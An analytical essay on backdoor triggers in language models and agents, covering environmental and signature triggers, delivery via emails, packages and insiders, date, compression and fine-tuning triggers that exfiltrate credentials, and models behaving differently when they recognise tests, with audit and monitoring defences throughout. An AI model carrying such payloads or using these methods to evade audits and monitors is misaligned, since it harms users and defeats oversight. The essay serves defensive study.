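An outside auditor can list the countries, companies and public figures that might interest a saboteur. A saboteur with good intelligence may know something that the list would miss, such as the internal name of a weapons project or the prefix a bank gives its servers. A private string like this is close to ideal as a trigger because it may occur every day at the target and nowhere else. An auditor could write thousands of realistic tests about banking servers without including the prefix.

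Writers of malicious software have been able to use such triggers for decades. In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) proposed programs whose instructions stay encrypted until the program reaches the right environment, and compared them to the sleeper agents in Cold War spy films. The method relies on a one-way function, or hash, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

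Let H be a hash function and N a string that exists at the target. In one version of the scheme, the program carries instructions encrypted with the key H(N), along with the value H(H(N)). Wherever it runs, it hashes each string it finds twice and compares the result with the stored value. When one matches, the program hashes that string once to obtain the key and decrypts the instructions. Someone who takes the program apart can use the stored value to check a guess, but cannot work backwards from it to the key or the target. Riordan and Schneier gave the example of a virus that decrypts its special instructions only if it finds the name of a certain machine on one company's network.

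Gauss, espionage software discovered in 2012, put a similar idea into practice. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2012) had recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East, but part of the program stayed encrypted. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that Gauss combined entries from the list of places where Windows looks for programs with the names of folders holding installed software, then hashed each pair 10,000 times. Only the right pair would produce the decryption key. The folder name in that pair began with an unusual character, perhaps a tilde or a letter in Arabic or Hebrew.

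Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. Eight years later, abc882 (2020) asked in *What ever happened with Gauss?*, a post on a password-cracking software forum, whether anyone had solved it yet. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists environmental keying as an established technique.

An ordinary backdoor in a model's weights has no such encryption, but nobody can reliably read a trigger out of the weights, so an outsider faces a similar guessing problem. It is in some respects harder than the one Kaspersky faced with Gauss, because the auditor of a model may not know whether a trigger exists and has to run the model to test each guess. Kaspersky knew that Gauss had a hidden payload and what kind of strings would unlock it, and could check each guess by calculation.

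### What an outsider can try one by one

An auditor's chance of guessing the trigger depends mainly on how many possibilities there are. Suppose the trigger is one of about 195 countries, and the payload appears on 70 percent of triggered inputs. Five runs with the right country then give a 99.8 percent chance of seeing the payload, and testing every country five times takes a modest 975 runs. If the trigger requires both a country and one of 500 large employers, there are 97,500 combinations, and testing them all takes nearly half a million runs, which is expensive but possible.

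Private strings quickly become too numerous to test exhaustively. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. At one test per second, trying them all once would take 6,600 years, or more than six years with a thousand copies of the model. A project name made of two common words is much easier to find. If each word comes from a list of 10,000, there are 100 million possible names, and a thousand copies could try them all in little more than a day. An auditor might also test hundreds of names in one prompt, provided the payload still appears when the names are mixed together. But the auditor has to guess the format, and a trigger that also depends on the task would multiply the number of tests needed.

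### Replaying the victim's own records

The victim does not have to guess the string, because it already has it. To defeat outsiders, Riordan and Schneier suggested building the key from the names of several machines on the target's network. A network of 1,000 machines has about a billion possible ordered sets of three names, which a computer can search quickly, but the internet as a whole has far too many to search. Riordan and Schneier also acknowledged that anyone who holds both the program and the environment that activates it can learn all its secrets. In a 2012 comment on Schneier on Security, a reader similarly argued that a tool that collected folder names from real machines would eventually find Gauss's key, since the right names had to exist at the target.

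A company considering an open-weight model can test it on inputs that its staff or software sent to an earlier model. It runs the test on machines with no outside connection, in case an input sets off a payload. It also runs the same inputs through an unrelated model and looks for cases in which only the new model does something harmful or strange. The company doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. If it finds a suspicious case, it can replace the internal names in that input with invented ones and run it again. If the behaviour disappears, one of the names was probably part of the trigger.

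A saboteur who relies on a natural string must usually know it before training ends, so the string is normally older than the model. If the company used the string regularly, it is probably in the company's records from that period. This helps the victim, because even a company that has never used AI can build test inputs from its old emails, documents and code.

Replay can test a large number of inputs. At Airbnb's rate of about 80,000 exchanges a day, a week's records would provide about 560,000. A name that came up once a day would appear about seven times. If the name triggered an obvious payload 70 percent of the time, the chance of seeing the payload at least once would be over 99.9 percent.

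Reviewing the results is harder than running the comparison model. Two unrelated models will word almost every answer differently, so the company needs an automatic way to pick out the differences that matter. If that filter flagged 1 percent of the week's inputs, people would have to examine 5,600 cases. The inputs are confidential, so the company should run the comparison model on its own machines too, rather than send them to another developer.

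A subtle payload could still go undetected. Seven triggered inputs are far too few to reveal a small rise in the rate of security flaws, and the comparison model also produces flaws, possibly at a higher rate. A paired test on the new model alone works better. It compares the model's output on the original records with its output on copies that use invented names. This can detect a backdoor triggered by any of the replaced names, but not one triggered by a layout habit that the copies preserve.

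The comparison model might have the same backdoor. Xue and colleagues designed their poisoned texts to work only on the intended model, so an unrelated model trained on them would probably behave normally. But the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size tried, and several developers could collect the same documents from the web. Two models with different names may also be built from the same earlier model. The company should therefore choose a comparison model from a different developer and with a known history, and treat agreement between the two models as weaker evidence than a direct check of the output.

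Records can leave out the trigger even when the victim produced it. If a company keeps transcripts of its calls but deletes the audio, replaying the transcripts cannot activate a backdoor tied to someone's voice. Replaying a request to an agent can also miss the trigger, because much of what an agent reads depends on what it has already done. The shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration saw the card fields only after it had filled a basket and gone to the checkout, so replaying the customer's original request without a working shop would never have produced the trigger.

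Finally, old records cannot contain strings that first appear after the test, such as the name of a new project. A saboteur would have to learn that name in advance to use it as a trigger, but one who can put a string into the victim's inputs doesn't need to know what will appear there otherwise.

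## What must a saboteur do to deliver a trigger?

A trigger that the saboteur delivers doesn't have to occur naturally, so random tests and replays of old records will almost certainly miss it. But someone has to get the trigger, intact, into an input that the victim's model will read, at a time when the payload is useful.

Suppose a saboteur sends emails to a company whose AI assistant reads incoming mail. One message in ten gets past the spam filter, and the payload appears for 97 percent of those that do. Each message therefore has a 9.7 percent chance of success, and sending 30 gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The number of messages needed doesn't depend on how many other people use the model, so the saboteur can target one company among millions of users. But sending them may leave 30 copies of the trigger in the company's mail system.

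### A trigger that works like a signature

In the best case for the saboteur, no practical amount of black-box testing will find a delivered trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and charges customers to learn which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

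In the first, simple version, the altered model turns each number in the input into a one or a zero, depending on its sign, and divides these bits into n groups. It then checks whether each group contains an odd or an even number of ones, and departs from its normal answer only if all n results match a secret pattern. A given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching, which for n = 2,048 is about one in 10⁶¹⁶. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

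In this version, anyone who inspects the model or collects enough triggered inputs can learn the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its publisher. A signature scheme has two keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and uses it to produce a signature for any message. The verification key checks whether a signature is genuine but doesn't help anyone forge one.

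The saboteur builds the verification key into the model and keeps the signing key. The model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives its normal answer unless the signature is valid for that message, which practically never happens in ordinary inputs. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the saboteur wants. To activate the backdoor, the saboteur signs the message with the signing key and writes the signature into the second part of the input.

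A vast number of inputs would set off the payload, but finding one without the signing key amounts to forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, no efficient black-box test can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

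Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second, called Activate, uses the key to slightly alter an ordinary input, and the payload never appears without this step. They also point out that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in normal data, since otherwise the backdoored model would do worse than a clean one on an ordinary accuracy test. A trigger that is undetectable in this sense therefore cannot turn up routinely in the victim's daily work. Someone who holds the key, or who has received an altered input from the holder, has to submit that input to the model.

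The guarantee covers only black-box testing. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the verification step from someone who examines the network, so a customer with the weights might notice it. For two simple types of network with one hidden layer, they built another backdoor that even an auditor with all the weights cannot detect efficiently. But the saboteur activates this backdoor by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who captures one triggered input can learn to trigger the model too. They left open whether one backdoor could resist both inspection and copying.

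### The xz Utils backdoor

A signature trigger had reached working software by 2024. Its author hid it in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Its target was SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Kaspersky's analysts examined it in Securelist's *XZ backdoor*. The attacker put commands inside the cryptographic key that a visitor presents when logging in, and the backdoor ran them only if they carried a signature made with the attacker's private key. Testers without that key had almost no chance of setting off the trigger by attempting logins. The matching public key was inside the software, scattered across 456 machine instructions.

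The signature also covered a fingerprint of the server, so a researcher who recorded a command sent to one machine could not use it on another. But in a newsletter, the security writer the grugq relayed an analyst's finding that a captured command could work again on the same server without the private key.

Freund discovered the backdoor through its side effects and posted a warning before he had worked out what would trigger it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that over several weeks he had noticed SSH logins using too much processing power and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. With the altered software installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the backdoor searched the program's tables of function names each time the program started, whether or not a signed command ever arrived. Few Linux distributions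 had adopted the altered versions when Freund posted his warning, and most of those had done so only in pre-release software.

This is somewhat encouraging for auditors of AI models, but a backdoor in a model's weights would probably not cause a delay, because a neural network does much the same arithmetic for every word it reads, with or without a trigger. The equivalent clue would be an oddity in the model's ordinary output, such as the backdoor activating without its trigger, and a careful saboteur would train the model to avoid those.

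The trigger for the xz backdoor would have been easy to deliver, because a server that accepts logins from the internet will read a key from anyone who connects. But an AI model that only a company's own programmers use takes no direct input from strangers.

### Emails, tickets and web pages

Many companies let strangers write to their models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that builds an assistant on a downloaded model to handle emails, support tickets and uploaded documents. The saboteur planted a backdoor in the model and published it without knowing who would use the model or for what. Once the assistant is running, the saboteur files a ticket containing sentences in a particular style, such as that of the Bible. The model then adds a web address chosen by the saboteur to its summary or draft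 reply. An employee may send the reply to a customer or save it in the company's knowledge base, where other people and other AI systems will find it.

To use this channel, the saboteur needs little more than a working address and a message that looks worth processing. The payload also has to be useful even if the saboteur never sees the model's output, since the reply may go to someone else.

Wei and colleagues tested the backdoor without a real company, mail filter or employee. They trained four open-weight models on general-purpose questions and ran them on 200 tickets from a public dataset. Every model produced the payload on at least 97 percent of tickets with the Bible-style trigger and on 1 to 2.5 percent of ordinary tickets. These accidental payloads make the backdoor easier to discover. At those rates, a company that tried the assistant on 120 to 300 ordinary tickets would have a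 95 percent chance of seeing the strange web address, even if nobody delivered a trigger.

Less conspicuous styles sometimes set off the payload by accident more often. In one Llama model, a legal style triggered it in 13 percent of ordinary inputs of the kind used in training, and in 73.5 percent of ordinary support tickets. A saboteur who had checked the model only on general questions would not have known how often support tickets set it off. The biblical style is more distinctive, but it puts words like "betwixt" into plain questions, which a support worker might well remember. Automatic filters had more trouble detecting it. One that looks for out-of-place words flagged about 80 percent of inputs in which the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", but none in the biblical style.

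A saboteur can put a trigger on a web page if the victim's model searches or browses the web. The saboteur has to predict what the model will look for and get the page ranked high enough that the model opens it. A page about an obscure component that only one manufacturer uses might reach the right victim with little competition. A page on a popular subject would set off the payload for many other users, any of whom might report it. The page also stays public, so auditors can give it to the model themselves.

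Delivery takes no effort if the person who wants the payload is also the user. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this later let users bypass the released model's safety guardrails. But such a user gains only what the model can do for their own account and can't access anyone else's conversations.

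A saboteur who can get text in front of a model could use prompt injection instead of a backdoor. This means hiding instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the model will follow them, and it can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is worth the extra trouble mainly if the model or its filters have become good at rejecting such instructions. The trigger doesn't have to read like an instruction, so it can get past a filter that looks for commands, and the saboteur can train the model to respond to it reliably.

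### Code, insiders and other agents

A coding agent reads whatever files it needs for its task, and many of them come from outside the company. Modern programs rely on packages, pieces of shared code that other people maintain, and a saboteur could put a passphrase in a comment or a variable name in one of them. For the trigger to fire, the victim has to install the package and the agent has to open the file that contains the passphrase. An agent can use a package for months after reading only its documentation, and a passphrase deep in the code would then never enter the model's input. The agent would be more likely to read a passphrase in the documentation, but people read documentation too and could notice it.

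An insider can avoid these uncertainties by putting the passphrase directly into the victim's files. The passphrase version of Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 attack relies on insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and government agencies, who could disguise the phrase as a variable name. Nobody has demonstrated this, but each step is plausible, since anyone with permission to edit a repository can add a harmless-looking name.

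But an insider with that permission could write the exploitable bug personally, so the backdoor needs some advantage over doing that. One advantage is that a reviewer who would reject a security flaw may accept an odd variable name. Another is that a single string in a file the agent reads at the start of every task could affect thousands of lines that the insider never touches. If someone discovers a flaw, the records will also show that the AI wrote it. The insider still runs a risk, because version-control systems record the author and date of every change, including the one that introduced the string.

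Banerjee also raises the possibility that a trigger could spread from one AI agent to another. A triggered agent would write the passphrase into its messages or files, and other agents running the same backdoored model would read it and do the same. The saboteur would then need to deliver the trigger only once. This too is conjecture. As an illustration, suppose that four other agents read each triggered agent's output, half of them run the backdoored model, and the payload copies the passphrase correctly 70 percent of the time. Each triggered agent then triggers 4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.4 others on average. Starting from one triggered agent, the 20th round would trigger about 840 more.

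With only two readers per agent, each agent spreads the trigger to an average of 0.7 others, so the spread dies out. It would reach about 1 / (1 − 0.7), or between three and four, agents in total, including the first. Companies that use several unrelated models, or that let agents exchange only short structured messages, would keep this average low even if they didn't know about the backdoor. If the trigger did spread widely, the same unexplained string would appear in hundreds of messages, and a program that searched for strings recurring across unrelated tasks could find it.

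### Keeping the trigger out

A company can try to block delivery without knowing the trigger. The bluntest way is to run the model on an isolated network with no outside mail or web access. Strangers then can't deliver the trigger, so the saboteur must rely on insiders or on material that employees carry in, such as documents and software updates. Isolation also makes it hard for a payload to send stolen data out. But a natural trigger, such as a private string already in use at the target, would still fire.

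Most companies want their models to read some outside text, so a more common measure is a list of approved sources. But approved sources often contain text from unapproved ones. In Wei and colleagues' scenario, the company's knowledge base is internal but includes answers based on customers' tickets. If an answer quotes a ticket word for word, an assistant that reads only internal documents can still encounter a trigger in that ticket.

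A third measure is to let the outside text in but change its form as it enters. In 2011, Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed this for computer chips in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*. A chip designer might hide a circuit that misbehaves when it receives one particular number, for example in a memory unit. Finding that circuit among millions of others is very hard, so they suggested scrambling the data before it enters the unit and unscrambling it on the way out. A memory unit can store and return scrambled numbers just as well as ordinary ones. The attacker can still send the trigger number, but the hidden circuit receives a different number and does nothing. In their simulations, the protection slowed programs by less than 1 percent on average.

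Scrambling is harder to use on the parts of a chip that calculate, because they must still produce the right result. The same difficulty applies to the whole of a language model, which can't summarise an email it can't read. The nearest equivalent is to have another program paraphrase the email, or translate it into another language and back, before the main model processes it. For code, a tool could remove comments and rename variables. Such rewriting should destroy arbitrary passphrases and most signatures, which depend on exact characters. It would probably also turn biblical English into plain English, though Wei and colleagues did not test that. The rewriting program must not have the same backdoor, or the trigger will act on it first.

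Even imperfect rewriting can force a saboteur to make many more attempts to deliver a trigger. If it lets the trigger through one time in twenty, the saboteur in the email example needs about 616 messages instead of 30 for a 95 percent chance of success.

A saboteur who expects rewriting can put the trigger in the meaning of the text. For example, an invoice for 17 ladders from a certain Norwegian town would still mention the ladders and the town after any faithful paraphrase. Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar limit for classifiers. They proved that averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input cancels any backdoor that depends on changes much smaller than the alterations. But a saboteur who knows the size of the alterations can design the backdoor to need larger changes. The company can respond with larger alterations, but these make the model's answers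 worse for everyone.

This is probably why Waksman, in a later doctoral thesis, treated scrambling as only one of three layers of protection. The first is a tool that searches chip designs for suspicious circuits, and the last is monitoring of the finished chip. He combined them because an attacker can potentially defeat any single method.

Agents that browse freely undo much of this protection. An agent that compares suppliers may open dozens of pages in a few minutes, each written by someone the company hasn't checked. Paraphrasing every page takes time and may corrupt the prices and part numbers the agent needs. Approved lists are hard to maintain when the task is to find something new. The saboteur's remaining difficulty is predicting which pages such an agent will visit.

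### Traces of a delivery

Even a successful delivery leaves a copy of the trigger wherever the victim company records the model's inputs. If someone notices the payload, the company can look up the input that produced it and rerun it on an isolated machine. It can then repeatedly cut the text in half, keeping whichever half still sets off the payload. If the trigger is in one line of a 1,000-line input, ten cuts are enough to find it. Five runs per cut, or about 50 in total, would very probably succeed even if the payload appeared only 70 percent of the time.

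How much a recorded trigger reveals about other deliveries depends on its type. If the saboteur uses one fixed passphrase everywhere, a single recorded delivery exposes it, and every other user of the model can search their own logs for it. Each delivery therefore risks exposing all the others. A signature trigger is safer in this respect because each signature is valid only for its own message. The captured input still proves that the backdoor exists, but a search for the same signature elsewhere would find nothing.

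A payload can also attack logs. The xz backdoor could replace a server's record of a successful login with one of a failed attempt, and it swapped the attacker's key for an empty one so that no trace of the command would reach the log. An AI agent with permission to change files on the machine where it runs might likewise delete its own records. The company has to store those records where the agent has read-only access or none at all.

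A company also has to keep its logs long enough to find the trigger in them. If sabotage went unnoticed for nine months, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have the input that triggered it.

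## Can a trigger tell testing from real use?

So far the trigger has had one frequency, p, because the auditor's tests came from the same kind of traffic as real use. Suppose instead that the trigger occurs in a share p_test of test inputs and a share p_use of real ones. The audit's chance of including the trigger then depends on p_test, and the number of firings in use depends on p_use. If the trigger is a condition that holds in 90 percent of real uses and in no tests, it fires 90 million times in 100 million uses, and no audit of any size will include it.

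This case most weakens the argument that the need to fire a trigger in real use limits its stealth. The trigger can be common in real use and still stay hidden in testing, as long as the model's situation differs between the two.

### Dates and later events

Auditors usually test a model before they rely on it, so a condition that becomes true later is missing from the test unless they simulate it. The year in *Sleeper Agents* was a trigger of this kind. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar trigger to two Qwen models that carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system message gave a year before 2026, the models did only the task. When it gave 2026, they also issued a command to upload the user's credentials to an outside address.

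The payload appeared on at least 99.6 percent of requests dated 2026, and on at most 0.6 percent of the same requests with earlier dates. None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones trained the same way.

The auditor can respond by varying the date across tests. Testing one date in each month of the next ten years takes only 120 requests and would almost certainly expose this backdoor. If the trigger also requires a certain kind of user or task, the auditor has to repeat each focused test at several dates. For example, repeating 300 tests at ten dates takes 3,000 tests.

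An auditor will find it harder to fake the date for an agent, which can check file timestamps, the newest versions of software packages or the front page of a newspaper. A saboteur could train the backdoor to stay inactive unless these agree on the date. The auditor can set the machine's clock forward and alter the files to match, but can't supply web content that doesn't exist yet.

News can also serve as a trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tied backdoors to headlines from after the model's training cutoff, when its training data ends. A benchmark written before the cutoff can't contain such headlines, so it would miss the trigger. But an audit usually takes place some months after the cutoff, and the auditor can test the model with real headlines from those months.

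A saboteur who bases a trigger on a particular future event has to choose one they can predict, such as an election or the Olympic Games, and an auditor can write test inputs about those too. The saboteur could instead make the model respond to any news it doesn't recognise, but then recent or invented headlines should set it off. The auditor's main difficulty is an event that the saboteur plans to cause, such as the launch of a company whose name nobody else knows yet.

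Pallakonda and colleagues also found a test that doesn't require guessing the date. They raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, and gave it ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the payload appeared in 2 to 4 percent of answers, while a clean comparison model never produced it in 12,000 trials. But they knew which command to look for, and they tried only one payload and one trigger.

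### Compression after download

A saboteur can exploit a change that the customer makes to the model instead of waiting for a change in the input. Many people who run open-weight models on their own machines use a compressed copy. The usual method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. For example, if the compressed format keeps only one decimal place, 0.58 and 0.62 both become 0.6.

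Two models with different parameters can therefore become identical after compression. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two such models can still behave differently before compression. A saboteur can thus publish a well-behaved model that becomes malicious when the customer compresses it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which attacked a popular format for compressed models called GGUF, describes the compression process (quantization) as the trigger.

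The idea began with image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reported backdoors that worked on 9 to 29 percent of triggered images before compression and on 96 to 100 percent after the victim reduced each parameter to four bits. Dardini and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload, in which a model translating military messages from English to Ukrainian swapped the words for friend and enemy. Their two models made no such swaps at full precision, but swapped 82 and 85 percent of the relevant terms after 4-bit compression. The messages were artificial and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

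A saboteur who publishes a model can't choose how customers compress it. Dardini and colleagues prepared one model for an 8-bit method. The model swapped 84 percent of the terms under that method, 46 percent under one 4-bit method and 5 percent under two others. The second model's swap rate fell from 86 percent to about 6 percent under all three 4-bit methods. The backdoor can fail if a customer uses a different method, but an auditor who tests a differently compressed copy can also miss it.

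More recent work reduces the saboteur's need to guess. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, prepared models to change their behavior under any of 13 common alterations, including quantization, pruning (removing some parameters or layers) and merging (combining the parameters of two models). Before alteration, the attack success rate was at most 6 percent. Afterwards, it was at least 20 percent in 137 of 156 combinations of model, payload and alteration.

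In one of their experiments, the backdoor also needed a phrase in the prompt. Its harmless payload made the model answer in Chinese instead of English. The table gives some results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Copy of the model | Payload with the phrase | Payload without it |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 95% | 0% |
| Smallest 20% of parameters removed | 96% | 1% |
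| Merged with another model (task arithmetic) | 94% | 2% |
| Three layers removed (LaCo method) | 8% | 0% |

An auditor who guessed the phrase but tested it on the published copy would have seen nothing unusual. Even a paired test is useless if the auditor runs it on a different model from the one the victim will use.

The auditor therefore has to test the exact file that the company will use, including any additions. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the main model untouched and hides in an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts the model's behaviour. Compression settings matter too. Some compression methods use sample text to decide how to round the parameters, and in one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, changing only that text raised the attack success rate from 16 percent to between 82 and 95 percent.

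An auditor who has both copies can also run them on the same inputs and compare the answers. This should be easier than comparing unrelated models, since ordinary compression leaves most answers much the same. It would have exposed the swapped military terms immediately. But it would miss the Chinese answers unless some input contained the phrase, so an auditor testing the right copy still has to find the trigger.

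### Fine-tuning after download

Companies also fine-tune open-weight models on their own examples. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models whose payload appeared only after fine-tuning. The saboteur did not need to know which examples a company would use. One payload was an unrequested advertisement. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it appeared in 0.3 percent of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, it appeared in 65 percent of answers when the examples were about mathematics, 47 percent for code and 44 percent for medicine.

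With a fourth dataset of general instructions, the figure was only 0.6 percent. An auditor who fine-tuned only on that dataset would have passed the model. The published model scored about ten points lower than a clean version on some benchmarks, but a customer without the clean version might not notice.

Another payload made models comply with harmful requests. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the compliance rate rose from 3 percent to between 56 and 95 percent, depending on the fine-tuning dataset. But ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safety training, and the same datasets raised an untampered model's rate from 4 percent to between 11 and 43 percent. A customer who sees compliance rise therefore can't conclude that somebody planted the change.

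An outside auditor can fine-tune the model on several datasets and test each result, but can't reproduce every customer's private data. Each customer therefore has to repeat the tests on its own finished copy, and again after each retraining. Many customers are poorly equipped to do this, and they could learn little about their own copies from a developer's or government's certificate for the original model.

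### Backdoors that count

A backdoor could also activate only after its trigger has appeared many times. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (March 2026), Ding, Yang and colleagues imagine a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a stock thousands of times, then begins to recommend it as part of a fraud. They argue that the delay would let ordinary words serve as triggers, because their early appearances wouldn't change the model's behavior.

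Their experiment was more modest, using BERT, an older model they had trained to sort short texts into categories, with the threshold set at 500 exposures. The payload almost never appeared before the threshold, and afterwards it succeeded 98.7 to 100 percent of the time on four datasets. The triggers were pairs of meaningless strings such as "cf" and "bb", and triggers made of ordinary words have only been proposed.

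A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so they can't store a count of how often a word appears across conversations. Ding and colleagues added a separate module to keep the backdoor's count, which by default resets to zero when the model reloads. If a company ran 50 copies of a model, each with its own count, and restarted them every night, it would take about 25,000 triggered inputs a day for every copy to reach 500.

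An auditor can compare the model's structure with the official design and look for such a module. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) instead put a counter in the software that prepares the model's input. As the number of distinct trigger words rose, the counter inserted different hidden markers, and the model's reasoning got worse in stages until its final answer was also wrong. A company that loads only the model's weights into its own trusted software does not run this counter.

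The auditor can also keep one copy running through a long test. Zhang and colleagues found the word "python" in 3.9 percent of the WildChat rounds they counted. At that rate, the copy would reach a threshold of 500 exposures after about 13,000 random inputs, and a threshold of 10,000 after about 256,000. The saboteur can set the threshold even higher, but then fewer victims will reach it.

Agents with long-term memory are harder to test because they keep records between sessions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews attacks that plant false records in this memory to make an untampered model misbehave later. Clearing the memory removes those attacks. In principle, a backdoored model could use the same memory to keep its count. A test that begins with an empty memory would then miss the payload, so the auditor should also test with a copy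 of the memory the agent has built up in use.

Within a single conversation, a model needs no outside memory, because it reads the whole exchange each time it answers. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) was the conversation's length. Once the text was long enough, the model produced a command to send the conversation history elsewhere. In conversations shorter than 500 tokens (word fragments, so a few hundred words), it did so 1 percent of the time. A test suite of single questions would rarely set off the trigger, but a long working session would do so without any special preparation. Still, at a 1 percent rate, 300 short tests would probably produce the command at least once, and an auditor who examined every output would see it.

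### Models that recognise a test

The most general trigger would be the model's own judgment that a situation is real. Current models often notice tests. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned the possibility of being in an evaluation much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. For this reason, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way.

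A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an estimate, based on the model's internal activity, that it privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of test transcripts.

None of this shows that anyone has planted a backdoor. A model can learn from ordinary training that certain tasks are tests, and may behave differently on them without any saboteur intending it. A backdoor would link that recognition to a chosen payload, such as stealing a password only when the task appears real. An auditor can look for either effect by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, but a difference in behaviour would not show whether someone had planted it.

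Recognising some tests is not enough to hide a backdoor. If a model recognised 29 percent of tests and produced an obvious payload in all the others, the auditor would see it almost immediately. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests, the model could mistake a test for real use only about five times in a million. The saboteur could make the condition stricter, so that the payload appears only when the model has unusually good evidence that the situation is real, such as a working password or a code repository with years of consistent history. The trigger would then fire less often, but it could still be thousands of times more likely to fire in real use than in a test.

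Auditors need realistic agent sessions, with long histories, working tools, believable files and servers that respond, so that a trigger can't easily tell a test from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of that model's safety tests, includes a forecast based on simulated deployment with traffic from the company's own coding agent, an approach similar to replaying a customer's logged inputs. It cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Some evidence of real use is also hard to fake. An agent could check whether a payment reaches a bank or whether a public website changes after it edits the page, but an auditor who allowed these actions would put real people at risk from the payload.

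### Testing after release

Once a model is in use, the auditor can examine its real outputs, which are produced under whatever conditions distinguish real use from testing. A common trigger then makes the backdoor easier to detect. If the trigger occurs in 90 percent of real inputs and an obvious payload follows 70 percent of the time, a random sample of five outputs has a 99 percent chance of including the payload. Tests dated 2025 could not detect the *SilentCall* backdoor, but a company that checked its agents' commands on the first working day of 2026 would have found it.

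By then the agents might have sent the credentials, so the check has to come before each command runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model reads the conversation to check whether the most suspicious ones fit the user's request. The monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands, which would be about 173 false alarms a day for a company whose agents issue 10,000 legitimate commands daily. The uploads were all the same command, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other payloads. The monitor also would not detect a security flaw in code the user had asked for.

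To find a subtle payload, such as a small rise in security flaws, the auditor can rerun tasks from real use under test conditions and compare the results. This works like a paired test, but the auditor doesn't have to know whether a difference is caused by the date, the session length or the model classifying the input as a test. The comparison fails if the payload also depends on a feature that few inputs contain, because the difference in the overall flaw rate is then too small to detect without millions of programs.

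## How narrow do planted triggers stay in practice?

A saboteur cannot write an exact condition into a neural network, although most of the calculations so far treat a trigger as one. The saboteur supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training finds some rule that fits them. Suppose every triggered example contains "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP", three terms from video streaming. A rule that requires all three terms fits the examples, but a rule that requires any two, or one that responds to streaming in general, may fit them too. The learned rule can therefore fire on inputs that only resemble the trigger, or fail to fire on some that contain it.

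### Payloads without the trigger

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports how often both errors occurred in three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model to retrieve an assistant's stored memories of its user and send them to an outside server when a query contained the trigger. Triggers were sets of one to five words from streaming, dementia care or AI education, which could appear anywhere in the query. The researchers tested each setting on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The last column below uses the false-activation rates to estimate how many false activations an audit of 10,000 similar prompts would produce.

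| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activations | Expected in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | 80–120 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 20–30 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 10–20 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 10 |

At a rate of 0.3 percent, the audit would produce about 30 payloads, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 10 trillion. Even 1,000 prompts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one payload.

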